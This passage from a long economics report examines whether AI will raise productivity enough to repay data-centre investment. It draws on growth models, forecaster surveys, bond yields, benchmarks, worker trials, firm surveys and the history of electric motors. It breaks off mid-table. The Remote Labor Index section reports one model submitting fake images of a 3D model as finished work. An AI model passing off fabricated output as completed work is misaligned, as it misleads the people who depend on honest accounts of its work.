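The two camps disagree more about the speed of automation than about whether bottlenecks exist. In Jones and Tonetti's slower case, machines at first take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that pace, they would need about 21 years to take over 30% of them. At 4% a year, the starting rate in the faster case, they would need about nine. The Epoch AI model allows for AI that can do that share within a few years, but it measures what AI can do, which can be far more than firms have handed over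 to it. Rapid progress in AI models supports Epoch AI's view of capabilities, but it is much weaker evidence of how quickly hospitals, builders and governments will change how they work.

If machines eventually do every task, the bottleneck argument no longer applies, and Jones and Tonetti agree that growth would then explode. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a response to their paper, attributes much of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. For anyone repaying a five-year loan on data centres, though, it matters whether machines can do nearly everything by about 2031.

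### What economists and forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with unusually accurate records, and 401 members of the public. In every group, the median forecast for American GDP growth in 2030 was 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in typical official and private forecasts.

The survey also covered a scenario of rapid progress, in which by 2030 AI did most cognitive and physical tasks better than people and as cheaply and reliably. Economists gave this a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Even then, their median forecast was for growth of 3.5% a year in 2050. AI experts expected 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. Economists were much less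 sure of their forecasts in this scenario, and their ranges for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%.

The table compares these forecasts with the growth models. Epoch AI's figures are for the world, and the others are for the United States or a typical advanced economy.

| Source | Assumption | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh | Business as usual | about 2% |
| Korinek and Suh | Machines do all work within 5–20 years | up to ten times business as usual |
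| Potlogea and Ho | AI can do 30% of tasks | over 20% |
| Potlogea and Ho | AI can do 40% of tasks, with extra obstacles | 12% |
| Jones and Tonetti | Machines improve as in the past | 2.5% by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti | All machines improve like computers | nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Karger and colleagues, all groups | Respondents' own expectations | 2.5% in 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, economists | Rapid AI progress | 3.5% in 2050 |
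| Morningstar, AI experts | Rapid AI progress | 5.3% in 2050 |

Cunningham had argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast it will improve. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement in long-run forecasts was instead about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Economists mentioned slow adoption, an ageing population, shortages of power and chips, and the lack of any precedent for double-digit growth in a rich country.

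The economists may have underestimated how soon capable AI would arrive. In the survey's slow scenario, by 2030 AI could do half of all freelance software jobs that take a person a day. The best public models already pass that mark on METR's software tasks, which makes slow progress in software look unlikely. This does not mean that the rapid scenario has begun, because METR's tasks have checkable answers, unlike many freelance jobs, and the survey's scenarios also cover robots and scientific research.

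Growth of 3.5% would be about 1.5 points above the usual 2%, an increase similar to the upper task-based estimates. That would be enough to repay the builders in several of the cases worked out earlier, but the economists forecast it for 2050, in a scenario they consider unlikely.

### What interest rates imply

Bond prices also reflect what investors expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that if people expected AI to transform the economy soon, real (after-inflation) interest rates would be high. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so rates would have to rise to attract savers. People who expected AI to cause a catastrophe would also save less, because they might not live to spend the money. Either expectation should raise long-term rates.

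The standard formula is:

real interest rate = impatience + expected growth ÷ willingness to shift spending over time

Wachter and Wachter set impatience at 2% and willingness to shift spending over time at 1. Growth of 2% a year then gives a real interest rate of 4%, and growth of 6% gives 8%. In May 2026, the US government's 30-year inflation-protected bonds paid 2.7%, below even the 4% implied by 2% growth. The formula tends to overstate rates, so the changes it predicts are more informative than the levels. Still, 2.7% is hard to reconcile with investors being confident that growth will soon triple.

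It is easier to reconcile with investors who think a transformation is possible but unlikely. If they see a one-in-five chance of 6% growth for thirty years and otherwise expect 2%, the formula raises the 30-year rate by only about half a percentage point. The bond's price depends mostly on the more likely outcome, in which people are poorer than they would be with 6% growth and so value the payment more.

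Risk weakens the signal further. In Wachter and Wachter's calculations, people who dislike risk save more when the future becomes less certain, which pushes interest rates back down. With moderate dislike of risk, the safe rate rises by only about half a percentage point even when AI has come to dominate the economy, while the extra return investors demand on shares rises by about three points. Faster growth would also make government debt easier to repay, so lenders would accept a lower rate on it, which could cancel another 0.2–0.4 points of the rise.

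The argument also assumes that the people who set bond prices expect to share in the gains. Workers who expect AI to cut their wages, as in Korinek and Suh's scenarios, have a reason to save more, which would push rates down. Rates can also rise for reasons unrelated to future wealth, such as heavy government borrowing or borrowing to build data centres. A low rate is therefore fair evidence against widespread confidence in an imminent transformation, but bond investors may be wrong, so it is weak evidence about whether one will happen.

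Share prices point the other way. In May 2026, the companies in the S&P 500 paid dividends worth 1.06% of their share price. Wachter and Wachter combine this yield with a 2.7% real interest rate and a 5% risk premium, and conclude that shareholders expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year after inflation, indefinitely. With a 3% premium, the expected growth rate would be under 5%, and it would be lower still after counting share buybacks. Share prices are therefore compatible with high hopes for AI, but they can be explained without expecting explosive growth.

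Higher returns elsewhere would raise the builders' costs too. If the safe rate rose by half a percentage point and the risk premium by three points, a required return of 10% would rise to 13.5%, and the yearly charge on equipment with a five-year life would rise by about 9%.

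## What have trials and company records found so far?

Tests on real work, experiments with employees and company records show what AI has done so far. AI has improved very quickly on the tests, but at the end of 2025 about nine in ten executives in a large international survey had seen no effect on their company's productivity.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index measures how much complete, paid work AI can do without help. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built it and introduced it in October 2025 (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). It contains 240 real projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in 23 fields such as architecture, 3D modelling, animation and data analysis. An AI agent, a system that carries out a long job by itself using software tools, receives the client's brief and files.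 Human reviewers then compare the agent's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

The best agent passed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Some of the progress came from how the testers ran the models, because in July they added a second agent that reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes.

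An AI model can complete projects acceptably and still not do them profitably. The 240 projects were worth about $144,000, or $600 each on average. The testers let Claude Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project. If it had spent the full $150 every time, each acceptable project would have cost about $930 in July, more than the average freelancer charged. At November's success rate and the same budget, each would cost about $360.

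Neither figure includes the human work of checking which outputs are acceptable. When the testers used AI reviewers for this, the reviewers overstated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the model itself.

The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours, so these are fairly large jobs. But each one comes with a full brief, while many employees spend much of their week working out what a customer or colleague needs.

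### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured mostly on software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at up to 27 hours for the best public models and found that it doubles about every 3.6 months.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their exact length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be 2.3 times longer or shorter. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily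 with length beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Most of these tasks also have answers that a computer can check, which makes it easier to train AI on them. METR's November update added work that needs judgement, and the models did worse on it. METR's staff considered none of the new AI tests that the models designed useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

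### Research inside the AI companies

AI developers use their own models more heavily than almost anyone else. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring the training of models to 25% for writing the code that serves models to customers.

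A 46% success rate on jobs of two to four hours implies a time horizon of roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's 27 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam calculated that, at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. The exact multiples mean little because they rely on extrapolation and researchers choose which tasks to hand over. But both comparisons suggest that AI handles much shorter jobs inside companies than in tests.

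The gains at these companies can still be large. METR examined Anthropic in October 2026 and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Outsiders cannot check this well, because *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Faster model improvement also doesn't necessarily mean more output per employee, since the company has been buying far more computing power.

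### Experiments with workers

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) describes the best-known experiment with AI in a real workplace. A software company gave 5,172 customer-support agents an AI assistant that suggested replies. Because agents got the tool at different times, the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting for it. Agents with the tool solved 15% more problems per hour. (An earlier version of the paper gave the 14% that Acemoglu used.) New and less skilled agents gained the most, while the best agents became only slightly faster and their quality fell a little. The company introduced the tool in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

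Trials with programmers have produced the most contradictory results. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui et al., 2025) covers 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, some of whom were randomly chosen to get a tool that suggests code. Those with the tool completed about 26% more tasks. In early 2025, METR ran a smaller trial with 16 experienced programmers working on software they already knew well. It allowed AI on a random half of 246 tasks, and the programmers took 19% longer on those. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%.

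METR's trial is small, but it casts doubt on any study that asks people how much time AI saves them. It is also harder for AI to help experienced people working on familiar software, because they already know most of what it could tell them.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both results were uncertain enough to be consistent with no gain. METR thought both figures probably understated the gain, because many programmers refused to give up AI for half their work. Some declined to take part, and others left out the tasks they most wanted AI's help with. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people willing to work without it, which makes this kind of trial less reliable.

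These trials all used tools older than the agents of late 2026. Epoch AI tried newer ones, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Doing the work as well as an employee is harder than helping an employee work faster, so a tool that fails Epoch's test can still speed up employees.

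### How many companies use AI, and how much

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 69% of companies, and 78% of American ones, used some form of AI. The US Census Bureau's business survey, the official American measure, found that only 18% of businesses used AI in December 2025, with 21% expected to do so within six months. A 2025 McKinsey survey found 88%.

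The surveys differ in whom they ask and what they count. Yotzov and colleagues count image generation, robots and self-driving vehicles as AI, and only 41% of the companies they surveyed used language models to write text. But the official rate of AI use has risen quickly from about 5% in February 2024.

Most companies use AI lightly. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 American finance executives near the end of 2025. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. The median company with fewer than 500 employees planned to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median larger company planned to spend $258. OpenAI's median researcher uses about $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, seven to nine times what these companies planned to spend per employee in the whole year.

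If private American employers spent $300 a year on AI for each of their roughly 130 million workers, they would spend about $39 billion a year. The true total is higher because a few companies spend far more than the median. But repaying the builders takes trillions of dollars a year, so typical companies would have to spend many times as much as they planned for 2026.

### What companies say they gained

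In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% of executives said AI had not affected sales per employee over the previous three years. The average gain was 0.29%, or about 0.1% a year. The easiest break-even case earlier in this report assumes $2 trillion of revenue and sellers keeping half of the benefit, and it requires 0.5 percentage points of extra growth a year.

The same executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, close to that 0.5 points a year. American executives expected 2.3%, or nearly 0.8 points a year. Executives in these surveys have forecast their own companies' sales and employment fairly accurately, but they have no comparable record of predicting the effect of a new technology.

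Baslandze and colleagues found larger gains. They asked executives how much AI had changed their company's revenue and employment, then subtracted the change in employment from the change in revenue. If AI raised a company's revenue by 1% and reduced its staff by 0.2%, for example, revenue per employee rose by about 1.2%. The average gain was 0.6% for 2025, and executives expected 1.8% for 2026. When the survey asked directly about output per worker, the answers for 2025 were higher, about 1.7% at small companies and 2.1% at large ones. Baslandze and colleagues think the measures differ because benefits take time to reach sales. People may also overestimate how much AI helps them, as METR's programmers did.

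Both surveys measure such small effects only roughly. Executives chose from ranges, which the researchers converted to single numbers. In the international survey, a company that reported a gain of less than 5% counted as 2.5%, whether the true gain was 0.5% or 4%. The averages therefore depend mostly on how many companies reported any gain.

Company revenue can also rise without any gain for the economy. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, the companies that reported the largest gains tended to use AI to improve products or reach customers, while cutting labour costs had no clear connection with productivity. Some of those customers may have come from rivals, whose losses would offset the gains.

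### What Danish payrolls show

Payroll records don't depend on executives' guesses. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked a late-2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of their pay and hours. The survey covered 11 occupations in which chatbots should help most, including software developers, accountants, teachers and office clerks. The study compared how pay and hours changed for chatbot users and similar workers who didn't use them, before and after ChatGPT appeared.

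The study found no difference in pay or hours, and its estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2% on either. Even people who used chatbots every day, or reported large benefits, earned no more than similar colleagues. Workplaces that encouraged AI use did not change how many people they employed.

Chatbots did change how people worked. In workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, supplied the tools and trained people to use them, 28% of workers used one daily and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. About 85% of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks. A few used AI to move into better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but they were too few to raise average earnings.

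The records cover pay and hours rather than output, so employers could have gained without sharing the gains with staff. They also end in December 2024, when most people used chatbots to answer questions and draft text. They show that chatbots changed pay little in their first two years, but they are much less useful for predicting the effects of agents that finish a day's work alone.

### Why a large gain on a task becomes a small gain for a company

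Suppose a consulting firm's 100 employees work a total of 4,000 hours a week and spend 1,000 of those hours drafting reports. Suppose also that a trial has found that AI cuts drafting time by 40%. The figures in this example are invented, but each step corresponds to something in the evidence.

| Step | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| All drafting in the firm | 1,000 |
| Drafting by the 60% of staff who use AI | 600 |
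| Time saved if they matched the trial's 40% | 240 |
| Time saved at 30%, because keen volunteers gain more than their colleagues | 180 |
| Left after a third of that goes on checking and correcting | 120 |
| Left after half of the remainder produces nothing extra | 60 |

The firm can now do the same work in 3,940 hours, so cutting the task's time by 40% has raised output per hour by about 1.5%.

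The first reduction comes from limited use. In Danish workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers in the exposed occupations had tried one at work, but only 7% used one daily.

Early users tend to be the people who expect to benefit most, so their results overstate what everyone else would gain. Trials can understate the gains. In METR's second trial, the programmers who relied most on AI often did not take part.

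Checking takes more time when mistakes are hard to see. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a summary of METR's research, software project maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed automatic tests, mainly because the code was poorly written or broke the project's conventions. A company relying only on the tests would have counted the rejected changes as finished work.

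The last reduction is the hardest to measure. The firm's partners may have to approve every report and have time for only so many a week. Clients may not want more reports. Staff may use the spare hours to make the same reports a little better, which clients may like but may not pay extra for. If the firm neither sells more nor pays for fewer hours, its accounts show no gain.

Better models help with only some of these steps. Suppose an agent drafted whole reports and saved 80% of the time, even counting the time spent checking them. If the same 60% of staff used it and half of the saved time still produced nothing, the firm would gain 240 useful hours, or about 6%. If everyone used it and the firm put all the saved time to work, it would gain 800 hours and could produce 25% more. But the partners would then have to approve 25% more reports each week and find clients to buy them.

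## Why can measured productivity lag years behind adoption?

"You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," the economist Robert Solow wrote in a newspaper review in July 1987, according to Stand-Up Economist's *Solow's computer age quote*. About one in four American workers used a computer then, according to The New York Review of Books. Yet *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that output per hour grew by only 1.2% a year from 1979 to 1997, down from 3.4% a year from 1948 to 1973. Economists call this the Solow paradox, and the small gains that companies now report from AI look similar.

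Growth did pick up about eight years later. Output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from 1987 to 1995, according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. It then grew by roughly 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s before the surge faded, according to *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026). Nine years of growth at 3% instead of 1.5% leave output per hour about 14% higher, a little more than a large ordinary technology would add.

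Part of the answer to Solow is that computers were still a small part of the economy. Triplett (1998), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, lists this among the standard explanations, and David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, gives the economist Daniel Sichel's arithmetic. Between 1987 and 1993, computer hardware earned about 0.9% of national income and its quantity grew by about 17% a year. Software earned 0.7% and grew by 15%. Multiplying each share by its growth rate and adding the results gives about 0.26 percentage points of growth a year, which is small enough to miss.

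That explains why computers added little in the 1980s, but not why they added so much more a decade later. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, thought the history of electric motors could explain it.

### Electric motors in old factories

Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1881 and 1882, and a factory probably first used an electric motor in 1883. But American manufacturing gained little productivity from electricity until the 1920s.

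Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the system that electric motors replaced. A steam engine or water wheel turned a long iron or steel shaft that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The whole system turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If the engine or a main shaft broke, a whole room or the whole factory stopped. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft, regardless of the order of the work.

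At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor that turned the same shafts. In some textile mills a single motor drove more than a thousand looms. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. Unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor, finally let them arrange machines in the order of the work and use light single-storey buildings that no longer had to hold up heavy shafting. They could also change one department without stopping the others.

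Annual TFP growth in manufacturing then jumped from less than 1%, its rate for about three decades, to more than 5% from 1919 to 1929, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003). In the figures Devine uses, output per unit of capital fell by 30% from 1899 to 1919, then rose by 52% in ten years. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

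Owners had sensible reasons to delay. A factory built around shafts still worked, and replacing it would have cost more than it saved on power and handling. Electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914, when state regulators took over from town governments and utilities could build large regional networks. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design the new factories. Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, quotes David on the need to build up "a cadre of experienced factory architects and electrical engineers".

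Electricity was only part of the cause. Relative to other prices, industrial wages were 50–70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, mainly because mass immigration from Europe had ended. David and Wright think higher wages pushed employers to choose and keep better workers, and that the new factories made those workers more valuable. Ford's assembly line also spread in the 1920s.

The table compares David's figures for the spread of motors with those for computers. The motor column shows electric motors' share of the mechanical power in American factories, and the computer column shows computers' share of the services that businesses got from all their equipment.

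| Stage | Electric motors | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.5% | 1889 | 1979 |
| About 5% | 1899 | 1985 |
| 11–14% | 1904 | 1990 |
| 38% | about 1914 | about 1997 |
| Productivity surge begins | about 1919 | about 1995 |

Productivity surged about twenty years after electric motors reached a 5% share, and about ten years after computers did. This difference is probably overstated, because only the computer figures include improvements in quality. David found that motors attached to individual tools and machines, which mattered most for productivity, spread about as fast as computers.

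### The productivity J-curve

In David's account, the gains come late because firms have to reorganise first. Statisticians also don't count that work as output, so measured productivity in the early years is lower than actual productivity. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) estimates how large this error could be.

A hypothetical firm has 100 employees, each producing $100,000 of output a year. For three years, ten of them stop serving customers and instead clean up the firm's data, train colleagues and redesign how the firm processes orders. Their work costs $1 million a year and produces know-how worth the same amount. Each $1 million of know-how adds $200,000 a year to output, starting the year after it is built, and for simplicity never wears out.

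| Year | Recorded output, $ millions | Know-how built, $ millions | Extra output from earlier know-how, $ millions (included in recorded output) | Measured productivity | Productivity with know-how counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 92 | 100 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 94 | 100 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 106 | 100 |
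| 5 | 10.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 106 | 100 |

Measured productivity drops by 10%, recovers slowly and then overshoots, which is the J shape. The last column counts know-how as equipment, so the firm's output includes the know-how it builds and its inputs include the know-how it already has. On that measure TFP doesn't change, because the investment in know-how earned an ordinary return. If it had earned more, the last column would have risen too. The 6% rise in output per employee is still real, but it comes from capital deepening with a kind of capital that nobody recorded.

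The firm gives up $2.4 million of output in the first three years and gains $0.6 million a year afterwards, so it breaks even only at the end of year seven, ignoring interest.

In a whole economy, firms start at different times, and the size of the error depends on whether more of them are building know-how or using it. In simplified form, Brynjolfsson and colleagues' formula is:

understatement of TFP growth = know-how per dollar of recorded investment × investment's share of output × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)

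Official figures understate TFP growth when software investment grows faster than the stock of software. If software investment is 2% of output, each dollar of it comes with $9 of unrecorded know-how, and investment grows by 12% a year while the stock grows by 8%, official TFP growth is too low by 9 × 2% × (12% − 8%), or about 0.7 percentage points a year. The error disappears when investment and the stock grow at the same rate, and it reverses when investment grows more slowly.

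### How large the error was for computers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level because of know-how connected with computer hardware and software. The gap was 11.3% at the end of 2004, according to the revised working paper. This widening implies that official figures understated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. In the 2018 draft, the total gap was larger, at 22%, and software accounted for about four fifths of it.

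These results fit the popular story of the computer boom less well than the name "J-curve" suggests. The error became noticeable only in the 1990s, so it cannot explain what Solow saw in 1987. The statistics were still understating growth during the surge of 1995–2004, so that surge was not the overshoot. In the draft, software had not reached the overshoot by 2017, and hardware had only just reached it, with official growth about 0.2 points too high in 2016. Unrecorded know-how also doesn't explain the slowdown after 2004, because when it is included, annual growth fell by 1.7 points instead of 1.2.

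The estimated size of the error also depends on share prices. The method treats any market value above a firm's recorded assets as know-how. Earlier work had found about $12 of market value for each dollar of computer equipment, with a wide margin of error, and the draft used $10. If investors overvalue firms that own many computers, or value them for other reasons, the method counts that extra value as know-how.

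Brynjolfsson expects something similar with AI, and Wells reports $9 or $10 of hidden investment for every dollar spent on technology. That ratio cannot hold for the data centres themselves, because roughly $650 billion of AI capex in 2026 would then mean about $6 trillion of hidden investment, nearly a fifth of American output. Applied to the $131 billion a year that customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic, the ratio gives about $1.2 trillion, or 1% of world output. Even that is probably too high, since an AI subscription is closer to rent than to a lasting asset. But a fraction of it would be enough to hide the 0.29% gain that executives reported over three years.

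### Other sources of delay

The slow spread of a new technology can by itself delay productivity gains. Electric motors took twenty years to go from 5% to half of factory power. Even if each new user's output had immediately risen by 20%, this would have added only about 0.45 percentage points a year to manufacturing growth.

Regulation can also delay gains. Cheap electricity depended on a change in who regulated the utilities, and an AI that reads medical scans saves little if the rules still require a doctor to read every one.

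People also have to find out what a general tool is good for. David describes how, in the 1980s, personal computers replaced machines built for a single task, such as dedicated word processors. The new programs made reports and slides look better but did little to change how groups worked together. Offices often spent the time they saved setting up the computer for the next job.

Some benefits never appear in output statistics. David's examples are 24-hour telephone booking for flights and worldwide hotel reservations, which made life easier for customers without adding to measured output. Free online services are a modern example. Syverson has calculated that such gaps are probably too small to explain the productivity slowdown after 2004. They also hardly matter to AI's builders, who can't recover the cost of a data centre from benefits that nobody pays for.

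### Whether AI will be faster

AI has spread unusually fast. More than a billion people use it four years after ChatGPT appeared. Electricity lit only 3% of American homes about twenty years after Edison's lamp. The official share of American businesses using AI more than tripled in under two years, while computers' share of equipment services took about five years to rise from 5% to 14%. These last two measures differ, because a business counts as a user even if it barely uses AI, but the gap in speed is large.

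Buyers also need very little equipment. A factory owner had to write off a building to get the full benefit of electricity, while a law firm can use a browser to rent the newest model in someone else's data centre. AI can do some of the installation work too, because it can write the code that connects it to existing systems, which no earlier general-purpose technology could do. Connecting a new tool to an old ordering system used to take programmers months, and agents now complete many software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

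Reorganising work takes longer than installing the technology. The consultancy Marsh surveyed more than 4,500 personnel and risk managers in 26 markets and concluded that most companies treat AI as an attachment to existing jobs and processes, according to *千亿美元砸向AI为何未能提升生产率？* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report. Factories did much the same when they connected electric motors to their old line shafts. Maria Basso of the World Economic Forum adds that the managers who would have to approve a reorganisation often have an interest in keeping things as they are. She thinks start-ups find the change much easier. New firms may therefore supply a good part of the productivity gain, as new factories did in the 1920s, but they would first have to grow large enough to affect the overall figures.

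Fast progress in AI can delay its benefits. David thought that constant new software kept offices from settling into efficient routines. A company that redesigns its work around this year's model may have to do it again next year.

Nicholas Bloom, an economist at Stanford, expects a major technology to take more than ten years to affect the whole economy. Steam, electric motors, computers and the internet had almost no effect on it in their first five years. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think that AI's capabilities are already exploding but still expect "long and variable lags" before GDP responds. For the next 10–15 years, they think 4–5% annual growth is a reasonable baseline and growth above 10% is extremely unlikely. Economists at the Federal Reserve also think that large and lasting productivity effects are likely, but that most of the change is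 still to come. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) sets out the evidence.

The delays caused by equipment and access should be much shorter this time, but the delay caused by managers probably won't be. If the lag is longer than five years but shorter than it was for computers, the broad gains would arrive around 2030, though two past cases are weak evidence for a date.

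### Telling a lag from a failure

A lag can excuse any absence of results, so no disappointing figure could count against the claim that AI's returns exist but are late. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) makes that claim when it calls the J-curve "the definitive answer" to the question of where the returns are. *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (2026) argues that weak early results are no reason to assume later gains. David himself warned that the benefits are not assured, and that firms can spend years on approaches they eventually abandon. The electric motor is also a selective example, because people retell its story only because it succeeded. Nuclear power came with promises of electricity too cheap to meter, and no productivity surge followed.

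In the example firm, useful and worthless know-how are hard to tell apart early on. If the know-how had turned out worthless, measured productivity would have been 90 in each of the first three years, instead of 90, 92 and 94. Few surveys could detect a difference that small. It would become clear only in year four, when the ten employees went back to their old work and productivity returned to 100 instead of rising to 106.

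If there is a lag, early adopters' productivity gains should grow with the years since they adopted AI, not stay flat as they would if AI weren't helping. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) proposes a way to test this. Firms that choose AI may have been doing better anyway, so the paper groups firms by how much of their staff's work generative AI could do, measured before the technology existed, and then tracks their productivity over time.

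The limited evidence so far is mixed. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Census Bureau data in which most early users of AI in industry went through disruption and then improved, as the J-curve predicts. Industrial uses are a weak guide to office work, though. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found no consistent link between deeper adoption and higher revenue per employee at large American companies between 2016 and 2025, which fits either explanation.

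Surveys could also look for the investment directly. If companies are putting 1% of their working time into know-how, about 24 minutes a week for each full-time employee, a survey that asked about training and redesign should find it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose a similar test, in which a technology does not count as general-purpose unless it is leading firms to build substantial know-how around it. A company that has bought subscriptions and changed nothing else has no hidden investment that could raise its productivity later.

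The rise in productivity during the computer boom looks like the end of a lag, because output growth also sped up. CSIS puts output growth at about 5% a year from 1995 to 2000, against a norm of 3%. Productivity also rose after the recessions of 2001 and 2009, but those gains don't look like the end of a lag, because they came from employers cutting hours faster than output fell or recovered.

Anyone who explains weak productivity by a lag should say when they expect the gains to appear. For single companies, the *AI Transformation Gap Index* puts most costs in the first 12–18 months and the gains over 24–42 months, so a company that reorganised in 2026 should be visibly ahead by about 2030. For the whole economy, Bloom's ten years, counted from the launch of ChatGPT, end in late 2032. If by then firms that rebuilt their work around AI produce no more per employee than similar firms that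 did not, a lag will no longer be a good explanation.

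## Do the gains show in national statistics yet?

American output per hour rose at an annualised rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is a rise of about 1.2% over the three months. Productivity grew by 2.4% over the year to the third quarter.

US labor productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019. That is well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019, but almost the same as the 2.2% average since 1947.

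### How little one quarter proves

In November the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated third-quarter productivity growth at 3.6%. A month later it raised that estimate to 4.9%, mainly because the government had raised its estimate of GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3% (Mutikani, 2026). The estimate of productivity growth over the year rose from 2.1% to 2.4%. That 0.3-point revision is as large as a small AI effect would be.

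The bureau also revises its figures down. It cut its figure for the last quarter of 2025 from 2.8% to 1.8%, according to Truflation's *Labor Productivity Shows Solid Increase Despite Q4 Revisions*, and its figure for the first quarter of 2026 from 0.8% to 0.3%, according to Quartz (2026). In the nine months before the latest quarter, productivity grew at only about 1.6% a year.

The bureau's first estimate for the third quarter of 2025 was also 4.9%, and the consultancy Capital Economics took it as a sign that AI was bringing lasting benefits. Growth then fell to 1.8% in the next quarter and 0.3% in the one after. The bureau must have since lowered its first estimate for that 2025 quarter, because it now describes the 2026 figure as the highest since 2020.

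### What total factor productivity shows

Output per hour also rises when firms buy more equipment, so total factor productivity (TFP) is the better guide to whether technology has improved. The table gives yearly growth rates from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026).

| Period | Output | Hours worked | Output per hour | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
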